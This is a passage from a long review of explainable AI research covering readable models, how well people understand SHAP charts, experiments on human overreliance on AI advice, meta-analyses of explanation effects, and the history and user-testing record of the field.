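They propose querying the model directly, by rerunning it many times with different values of the feature. A bank could try a range of higher incomes for the loan applicant and report which would have been enough, as in the earlier example of the borrower who needed £45,000. Applicants usually can't run the bank's model themselves, so they depend on the bank to do it.

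### Models readable from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should instead build models people can read. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build a readable alternative.

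The case for using a readable model instead of a proxy is strong for tables with a modest number of named features. A proxy is least trustworthy where it disagrees with the original model, and if it never disagreed, it could replace the original. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, matched a neural network on the defendants' records, with both at 84%, and beat it on German credit data, with 74% against 70%. These results run against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate.

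Other results are less favourable. On the heart-patient data used to test TREPAN, the ordinary tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, although TREPAN's own tree made up most of the difference and was just as readable. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a formula with five to ten features does not suit text. Rudin gives an example from computer vision, but a short list of features that means something to a person is much harder to find for language and images. Explanation methods are also worth keeping because an organisation may have to examine a model that somebody else built.

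### Data scientists and an odd birthday

Rudin's proposal assumes that people can understand a readable model. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested both this assumption and SHAP, using two models. The readable one was a generalised additive model (GAM), which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. The other was a large collection of decision trees, explained with SHAP charts. Both used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with almost the same accuracy (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the trees).

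The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted similar problems in the data. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. They then watched 11 data scientists explore the data and a model with one of the two tools. On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four participants noticed the jump at 38. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", before deciding that it made sense.

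The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience online. Although everyone had access to a tutorial, only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a local explanation meant, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. For the two kinds of global chart, only 1.9% gave an accurate description. Explaining a score in one's own words is harder than identifying the most important feature, but someone who doesn't know what the score measures can't judge whether it is reasonable.

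About half of the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Most participants thought the model was ready to deploy. Those who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in it, but they were about as willing to deploy it as those who saw the correct charts.

People using the GAM read their charts more accurately than those using SHAP and found the task less demanding. This supports Rudin, with reservations. The two groups saw different charts as well as different models. Most of the researchers also worked at Microsoft, which develops the GAM software, although they had registered their main comparisons in advance. Many GAM users misunderstood what they saw, so users still need to know how to interpret even a readable model.

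### SHAP in plain language

If data scientists struggle with SHAP charts, lay users are unlikely to do better. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data protection law, even experts called the charts confusing, and one thought plain text would suit the average consumer better. Another still saw some use in the charts, because a customer could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

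Several teams have since turned SHAP's numbers into sentences, often with a language model. In the tests for *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated their confidence in having understood the model at 1.6 out of 5 with the chart alone and at about 4 with an explanation written for their background. Doctors' ratings rose less, from 3 to 4. *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025) reports that people at every technical level preferred a chatbot's explanation of a battery's condition to the SHAP chart. But everyone saw the chart first, so they may have found the text clearer partly because they already knew the example.

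Text can accompany a chart instead of replacing it. The clinical experts who tested *CHiRPE* (2026), a system for analysing clinical text, gave their highest ratings to symptom charts combined with written summaries.

Practitioners also wanted less detail. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes industrial experts who skipped the list of contributions and looked for the recommendation. In response, the developers put a one-sentence summary first, removed the raw SHAP values and rounded the numbers, so that a pressure of 166.8 bar became 165.

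*Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) presented the same kind of information as short stories for non-experts. In two types of example, 80% and 82% of respondents agreed that the story was coherent, compared with 66% and 74% for the SHAP charts. Respondents thought the charts better protected private data and details of the model, probably because the stories seemed to reveal more.

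A clearly worded explanation is little help if users don't understand the features it mentions. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) addresses this by choosing the model's inputs partly for how well people understand them. Its program then writes a sentence from the SHAP contributions and adds any features that count against the prediction as a caveat.

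These studies mostly measured people's opinions of the explanations rather than their decisions. The reviewers in Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study saw both a SHAP chart and short written reasons, but none of the eight versions made their decisions more accurate.

Plain wording can even make a misunderstanding more likely. "Your income raised your score" sounds like advice to earn more, although income's contribution to the score doesn't show what a higher income would do. The sentence also leaves out the comparison, which might be with the average applicant or with someone who earns nothing. A more careful writer would name the comparison and run the model at several higher incomes before suggesting that the applicant earn more.

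## Whether explanations improve users' decisions

A loan officer can find an explanation clear and still make the wrong decision, so researchers also test decisions directly. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to three groups and give everyone the same cases, for which the researchers know the correct answers. One group decides alone, one sees the AI's answer before deciding, and one sees both the answer and an explanation before deciding. The researchers then compare how many decisions each group gets right.

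A fair test of an explanation compares people who see the AI's answers with explanations to people who see the same answers without them, because any gain over people working alone may come entirely from the answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in many early studies the AI was far better at the task than the participants. In one of these studies, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI was right 87.0% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore look for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

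Researchers also count two kinds of mistake people make with AI advice. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Someone who avoids both relies on the AI appropriately.

### Ten points more agreement

Suppose a loan officer must approve or refuse 100 applications. Without explanations, the officer accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Explanations make the AI more convincing, so the figures rise to 90% and 70%. The table shows the officer's correct decisions, which are the right answers accepted plus the wrong answers rejected.

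| | AI right on 50 applications | AI right on 80 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 40 + 20 = 60 | 64 + 8 = 72 |
| With explanations | 45 + 15 = 60 | 72 + 6 = 78 |

When the AI is right half the time, five extra mistakes cancel out five extra correct decisions. In general, if the AI is right with probability p and agreement rises by d in both cases, accuracy changes by

pd − (1 − p)d = d(2p − 1).

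With the better AI, the officer makes six more correct decisions but is no better at telling good advice from bad, and would have scored 80 by accepting all of its advice. In an experiment with a very accurate AI, an explanation can therefore look useful when it is only persuasive.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to judging reliance on AI by how each case turns out. Suppose two loan applications are identical, the AI predicts that both borrowers will default, and only one does. By the usual definition, the officer should have followed the AI in one case and not in the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer follows the judgment, the AI's or their own, that is more likely to be right given what the officer can know at the time.

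They also show that people can get a perfect reliance score and still make poor decisions. For example, an AI might label only 10% of images correctly, but give explanations that always let people tell whether it is right. When it is wrong, they label the image themselves. Everyone who does this uses the AI's advice as well as possible, but someone who is right 80% of the time alone will reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% accuracy, while someone who is right 50% of the time will reach only 55%.

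### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula that used two or eight features. Some saw the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions.

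In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so seeing it had improved their understanding of the model. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. Both groups would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

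The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it far too high. Participants who could see that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom could have spotted the problem, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of participants who could not see the formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

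The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model's mistakes less when there was no warning, but the warning left no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the figures in the formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

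The experiments were large, and participants in different groups saw the same predictions for almost every apartment, so little besides the presentation could have caused the difference. However, the experiments tested only laypeople and one kind of model, and participants received a flat fee, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake.

### Reviews and logic questions

Bansal and colleagues paid participants for correct answers. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Participants judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that the two together could do better than either would alone. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

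The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, either LIME or one of the researchers highlighted phrases to serve as the explanation. For the logic questions, a researcher condensed the explanations in a test-preparation book and wrote similar arguments in favour of the wrong options.

People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When they also saw LIME's highlights, they were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing just the AI's answer and confidence.

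Explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to make people more accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Ye and Johnson had already found that explanations made auditors more willing to accept advice, and in this study the effect extended to bad advice. Because the AI was right on 84% of reviews, a one-point gain in accuracy on those reviews would offset a loss of about five points on the rest.

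Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes in that task, which Bansal and colleagues suggest taught them to be wary of it.

This is strong evidence that highlighting words doesn't improve decisions. The team included Marco Tulio Ribeiro, one of LIME's inventors, so it was unlikely to be biased against the method. Poor highlighting by LIME can't be the main problem, because the researcher's own highlights did no better.

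### Pooling the experiments

Three meta-analyses combine results from such experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers 33 studies of explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments on people working with AI, with or without explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI.

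All three use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 percentage points.

| Analysis | Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haag | AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
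| Haag | AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

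Haag's figure of 0.09 is the most direct estimate of what explanations add. If users' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this would be less than one extra correct decision in 100. The estimate may be too high, because the studies rated at highest risk of bias on a standard checklist had the largest average effect (0.28), while those at low risk averaged 0.05. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07, and its interval includes zero.

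Haag also compared types of explanation. Explanations that show how much each feature mattered, as LIME and SHAP do, had an average effect of 0.11. Similar examples averaged 0.07, and explanations of what would have changed the answer averaged −0.02. These differences were not significant, so there is little reason to think designers could solve the problem just by switching types.

The effects of explanations varied less between settings than one might expect, so the average is less likely to hide large benefits in some and harm in others. When Haag removed five extreme results, the rest varied little more than they would by chance. However, the analysis covers only accuracy on right-or-wrong decisions, and it leaves out studies in which people saw explanations after deciding and could learn from them for the next task.

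In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. Performance did depend on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

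Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, the users who most need an AI's help are also the least able to catch its mistakes.

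In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This result is exploratory. The researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments one at a time, so some other feature of the experiments with explanations may account for the gains. Explanations could also produce larger gains simply by persuading users to accept more answers from a stronger AI, as in the loan example.

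### Making people think first

One proposed cause is that people barely read explanations. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that most people don't want to make the effort to work through every explanation. These users instead form a general opinion of the AI, and may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

In an experiment on ways of making people think about an AI's advice, 199 crowd workers saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some workers saw all this immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

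These obstacles, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately. Workers still accepted some wrong suggestions in cases where they would have done better alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't.

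*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) notes that the obstacles also reduced reliance on correct suggestions. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from general caution rather than closer reading.

In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting its answers, so they must have read it, yet they corrected its worst mistake less. Inattention to the formula can't explain this result either, but they seem to have paid too little attention to the apartment. Asking people for their own estimate first is a sensible remedy for both problems, because it makes them examine the case before they see anything from the AI.

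### Paths through a maze

Fok and Weld blame the content of the explanations, most of which describe how the AI reached its answer without letting the user check whether that answer is right. If an AI draws a path out of a maze, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. If it gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and shows a passage from a trusted source, the user can read the passage. But highlighting the enthusiastic phrases in a film review doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the critic may go on to say that the film was terrible. And no explanation can let a judge check today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year.

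Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from other researchers' studies. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did better than either alone only three times, and in those three they also did so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were already available, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

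If explanations improve decisions only when users can check them, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than most of the research on saliency maps and proxy models assumed. A reason that users could check would help them even if it had nothing to do with how the AI found the answer, but a faithful list of a thousand weights would not. Developers looking for faults in a model still need faithful explanations.

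Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people won't check an answer if checking takes too much effort. Over five studies, they gave 731 crowd workers mazes with four exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, recommended an exit. It explained its choice by highlighting a path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the highlighted path reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. It made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve without help, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. Replacing the highlighted path with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

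In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer. The colour change is less useful than this result suggests, because a program that can detect the crossing has already detected its own mistake and could withhold the answer.

The maze studies are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, which designers can influence. They also show that an explanation doesn't always help just because people can check it. Participants could check the suggested path in mazes of every size, but it helped only in the largest. Effort doesn't fully explain overreliance, though. Bansal and colleagues paid participants for correct answers, and their highlights took little time to read, but the highlights couldn't establish whether a review was positive. An explanation seems to help most when it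 lets people verify an answer much more easily than they could do the task themselves.

Few of the decisions in which people use AI are like this. A SHAP chart for a loan application shows nothing as plainly wrong as a path through a wall. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose bad reasoning, for instance by highlighting something outside the lung in a scan for lung cancer. But users have to notice the bad reasoning and act on it, and heatmaps that highlighted the collar bones did little to protect Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians from a biased model. The AI may also be right for a bad reason, and a user who then rejects its answer makes a mistake.

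### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In all these experiments, the AI recommended an answer and the explanation supported it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller, a computer scientist in Australia, proposed dropping the recommendation. In his alternative, evaluative AI, users consider their own hypotheses and the program supplies evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects melanoma could see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, then do the same for a harmless mole.

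One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence:

log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

Here, h is the hypothesis and e is a finding. The weight is positive if the finding is more likely when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20% of other marks. The ratio is 3, so the weight is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. If 10% of melanomas have an even colour, compared with 40% of other marks, that finding's weight is about −1.4. For a mark with both features, the weights add up to −0.3, if the findings are independent given the diagnosis. The doctor sees that the evidence is mixed, which a recommendation of "not melanoma" would not show.

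Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach in experiments with people. The approach led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone, but participants were slightly more likely to reject good advice than those who saw a recommendation. The results are encouraging, though Miller was testing his own idea. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the approach to images. In a demonstration on skin cancer, the tool shows evidence for and against several diagnoses.

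Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar when they highlighted evidence for the AI's two most likely answers. In their pilot study, participants accepted wrong advice less often than when they saw highlighted evidence for only one answer, but they were not more accurate overall. But they still saw a recommendation, so they could agree with it without weighing the evidence.

Evaluative AI also requires more work from its users. Fok and Weld class it as a form of cognitive forcing, which can improve accuracy but takes more time and effort. Buçinca and colleagues' participants disliked the designs that made them work hardest. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best choice for decisions at scale, such as when a bank must process thousands of applications.

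## Who explanations were built for and who tested them

Explanation methods have had some of their clearest successes in helping the people who build AI systems. Having to state reasons exposed a medical error in the Digitalis Advisor, and Grad-CAM led researchers to the gender bias in a classifier of doctors and nurses. Mueller and colleagues write that first-generation explanations were meant to help researchers and other stakeholders understand a system and to justify its behaviour to users. There is better evidence that they helped researchers than that they helped users, possibly because researchers designed explanations for people like themselves and seldom tested them on anyone else.

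### Engineers and loan officers

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, to find out who uses explanations at work. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The rest described how their organisations used these methods. Explanations of single predictions went mostly to machine-learning engineers, who used them to check a model before releasing it. Shapley values were the most common type, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

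Bhatt and colleagues list eight of these uses, five for engineers and three for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. They class the last three groups as domain experts, not end users, although they define an end user partly as someone who makes decisions based on a model's output, as loan officers do. So some users did see explanations, but the list includes none for borrowers or others affected by the decisions. In all eight cases, the listed criterion for judging explanations was something an engineer could calculate, such as completeness or sensitivity, and not whether anyone had understood them.

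The interviewees had several reasons for not showing explanations to end users. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked revealing private data. Explanations also often conflicted with experts' beliefs, partly because models learn misleading correlations. Engineers can use such explanations to fix the model, but customers could use them to contest decisions, so an organisation's interest in withholding them may conflict with customers' interest in seeing them.

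The interviews are good evidence of how organisations used explanations around 2019, but weaker evidence of what users wanted. The second group consisted of executives, researchers, engineers and professors. Most of their organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they may have been more interested in transparency than most. Even these organisations sometimes treated explanation as a formality.

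### The explainability winter

Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s the "Explainability Winter". Expert systems had lost favour, and many people doubted that AI could produce useful tools. With fewer expert systems around, researchers published less on how to explain them.

Researchers also worked on explaining other kinds of program. Marek Druzdzel and Max Henrion studied how to explain systems that reason with probabilities. Their explanations presented scenarios, describing how likely the best option was and covering less promising alternatives. Other researchers worked on case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. In the 2000s, researchers also studied how to explain recommender systems, which had to make sense to ordinary shoppers. The abbreviation "XAI" comes from this period too. *From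 Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) credits it to Michael van Lent and his co-authors, who in 2004 described a system that explained the behaviour of small military units.

Some of these researchers paid close attention to users. In the early 1990s, Kenneth Ford and colleagues built NUCES, which used an expert's maps of how the relevant concepts were connected to diagnose heart function from scans. They realised that users could browse these maps, with the expert's videos and example cases attached, instead of reading a rule trace. In a 1995 experiment, de Greef and Neerincx found that people with little expertise did better with a statistics program when its interface followed a model of expert reasoning. In 2001, researchers working on devices that sense their surroundings argued that such devices should show people what information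 the devices have, how they arrived at it and what they are doing with it.

The winter was therefore mainly a decline in work on expert systems. Mueller and colleagues themselves note that researchers in these other areas often reached the same conclusions as the second generation. Those lessons were still available when neural networks revived interest in explanation, but many of the researchers who took up the subject came from elsewhere.

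### Separate literatures

In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) used citations to map this separation. They started with 104 papers they considered formative and 261 from a keyword search, then removed irrelevant ones, leaving 289 core papers. They collected 12,412 papers that cited these and drew a map in which two core papers appear close together if many later papers cite both.

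Research on expert systems, probabilistic networks and case-based reasoning influenced later work on explaining intelligent systems, but recent work on interpretable machine learning had few links to that earlier research. Abdul and colleagues suggest this may be because the old methods are obsolete, the new researchers are solving different problems, or they have neglected the older work.

All three probably apply to some extent. A routine for translating MYCIN's rules doesn't help calculate a gradient, so a paper on saliency maps has little reason to cite it. But the finding that users want reasons as well as a record of steps doesn't depend on how a program works. The citation map can't show how much each of the three contributed, and it probably exaggerates the separation because recent papers had little time to be cited alongside older ones.

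Researchers on intelligent and sensor-based systems emphasised trials with real users, whereas those on interpretable machine learning mostly tested their work on standard data sets. Abdul and colleagues work in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and recommend that their field take the lead. They therefore had an interest in finding a gap that their field could fill, though this doesn't invalidate their comparison.

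The separation has since narrowed. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and found the field becoming increasingly multidisciplinary.

### Inmates and asylums

Tim Miller, who later proposed evaluative AI, had made the criticism more bluntly with two colleagues in *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017). They argued that most AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, because the people who understood a model best were deciding what counted as a good explanation of it. They borrowed a comparison from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had likened programmers designing software for themselves to inmates running an asylum.

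They wanted researchers to use what psychologists and philosophers had learned about how people explain things. Those fields had found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, as Willie Sutton's reply to the priest illustrates, and that they expect one or two causes rather than a complete list.

To support their case, Miller and colleagues examined the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 of its 23 items to be about explainable AI. Five of the 17 cited relevant research on how people explain things, and only one of those based its approach on that research. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, and four of the other 14 reported tests with people.

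The sample is tiny, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show that third-generation researchers simply forgot about people. The only item that based its approach on social science was a 2005 review of case-based reasoning, from the middle of the explainable-AI winter. *Explanations in knowledge systems*, the second-generation paper by Swartout, Paris and Moore, scored zero for both social science and testing. LIME also scored zero for social science, though Miller and colleagues praised its inventors for learning what people needed through their own experiments.

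Social science is not always a safe guide for designers. Miller and colleagues report that people prefer simple explanations to more probable ones, and suggest that simpler explanations might help build trust. But experiments on reliance have since shown that people can easily trust an AI too much.

### DARPA pays for psychologists

The largest attempt to put users first was the Explainable AI programme at the defence agency DARPA. According to the website of XAITK, the programme's software toolkit, DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective applicants, already listed the psychology of explanation as a separate technical area.

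Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was for end users to understand AI systems, trust them appropriately and manage them effectively. The intended users included an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an AI system's recommendations to investigate, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know how it will behave.

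Eleven teams developed explainable models and interfaces for them. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation work for people, and produced the 2019 review by Mueller and colleagues. The Naval Research Laboratory acted as independent evaluator. With help from the psychology team, it drew up a common framework for experiments, which compared four conditions:

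- the new system with its explanations;
- the same system without explanations;
- the same system with only part of each explanation;
- a leading conventional system that could not explain itself.

The framework covered users' satisfaction, mental models, performance and trust. Gunning and Aha accepted that an automatic measure would be convenient but insisted that researchers had to test how much an explanation helped people.

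Some second-generation ideas returned too. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley distinguished "reflexive" explanations, which a system generates regardless of who will read them, from "rational" ones, which it selects using a model of the user's beliefs. Kass and Finin had argued for something similar in 1988.

Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summarised the results for DARPA. Of the 12,700 participants in the studies, 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own and 1,900 had a researcher guiding them. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, which fits the results of the maze experiments. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

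Turek also concluded that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. This conflicts with several of the experiments on reliance, including Bansal and colleagues' tests with beer reviews and logic questions. Turek's slides give no effect sizes and do not specify what kind of help. An explanation might help someone predict an AI's mistakes without helping them make a better decision. In one of the programme's studies, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to explain how an AI recognised a collapsed lung. They could then predict the AI's answers better than they could identify the condition.

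The programme shows that some of the third generation did consider users. It had less influence on the explanations most people were likely to see, because Grad-CAM and LIME were already published when it began in May 2017, and SHAP appeared that year. The teams chose their own test problems and ran their own first evaluations, so the testing was less independent than the presence of an outside evaluator might suggest.

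The programme's results also make it harder to blame disappointing explanations entirely on researchers' lack of interest in users. If that were the main problem, a four-year programme with its own psychologists should have produced explanations that clearly improved decisions in most settings. Turek's conclusions are more qualified. The MYCIN group had also surveyed physicians, and the migraine system that Forsythe criticised had followed months of fieldwork. Studying users helps researchers discover that an explanation doesn't work, but it may not show them how to write a better one.

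### One in five, or fewer than one in a hundred

Estimates of how often researchers test explanations on people vary widely. Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from 12 major AI, machine-learning and data conferences between 2014 and 2020, and read the 312 that introduced an explanation method. About one in five of those papers included a test of the method with users, and one in three contained only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable.

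In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 0.7% of explainable AI papers reported some kind of human evaluation. They collected 18,254 papers from Scopus, a large research database, then searched these for ones whose title or abstract suggested a test with people. Of the 253 that remained, 16 were off topic and 128 reported a human evaluation.

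They also cite an earlier survey by Wells and Bednarz of explanations for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

| Survey | Papers | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 research papers from a reading list | 29% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 introducing a method | about 20% |
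| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a keyword search | 0.7% |

(Suh and colleagues write that none of the papers Miller examined included empirical testing, but this is a mistake.)

Much of the difference comes from the second search, which looked for "human", "user" or a similar term shortly before one of a few other words, such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Those words did not include "study", so an abstract containing "a user study with 40 doctors" would not have matched unless it also contained one of the other phrases. The search would also have missed papers that mentioned their experiments only in the main text.

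The two surveys also used different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while Suh and colleagues counted almost any paper that mentioned explainable AI in its title or abstract. The latter could include papers that simply applied SHAP to a new dataset and didn't necessarily need their own user study.

Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human evaluations, the true figure would be only 7%. But they did not score the other 18,001 papers, so they had no basis for treating a tenfold undercount as the likely limit. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of those papers would have given a much better estimate. The 0.7% is the share of papers that this search could identify as having tested explanations on people, and it is too low to use as an estimate for the field.

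The one-in-five figure is more reliable, though only for the conferences and years that Nauta and colleagues covered. It may be slightly low because they did not read appendices, where authors sometimes put their user studies. None of the 12 conferences specialised in human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

Suh and colleagues' findings about the papers they read are more useful than their headline. Of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement, 109 included no test of the method on people. In some of these, researchers compared explanations with labels that people had supplied earlier, and in others they assumed that a short explanation in plain language must be understandable. Among the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of the intended professionals, and some relied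 on two or three experts. In many cases, researchers did little more than ask people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Even one in five therefore overstates how often researchers had good evidence that an explanation worked for its users.

### Reasons to skip the user study

Researchers have an incentive to evaluate explanations automatically. A program can score thousands of versions of an explanation before a team has finished recruiting participants. It might measure an explanation's length, or delete the features marked as important and check whether the model's answer changes. Doctors and fraud analysts are also expensive to recruit, and a researcher who wants to publish a new algorithm may have no experience of running experiments on people.

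Nauta and colleagues give several arguments for automatic measures besides cost. User studies tend to favour simple explanations that match people's expectations, even when a less appealing one is more faithful to the model. If a model makes decisions for bad reasons, people may blame a faithful explanation for looking wrong. Many studies also depend on poorly paid crowd workers, and the results are usually hard to replicate. Testing a rough early design with users can lead researchers to abandon a good idea or see promise in a poor one.

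These arguments are convincing when the question is whether an explanation is faithful. For example, Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test exposed faults in saliency maps that looked sensible to people. Automatic measures are much less convincing as evidence that an explanation is useful. In studies by Colin and colleagues and by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, these measures failed to predict what people found helpful or clear.

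Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose framework Nauta and colleagues discuss, recommend using automatic measures mainly after user studies have confirmed that people can understand the general type of model. Miller and colleagues are more permissive, accepting automatic measures for methods in early development and not expecting every paper to include an experiment on people. Their position is reasonable for any one paper, but if researchers keep publishing new methods and leave the later tests to others, those tests may never happen.

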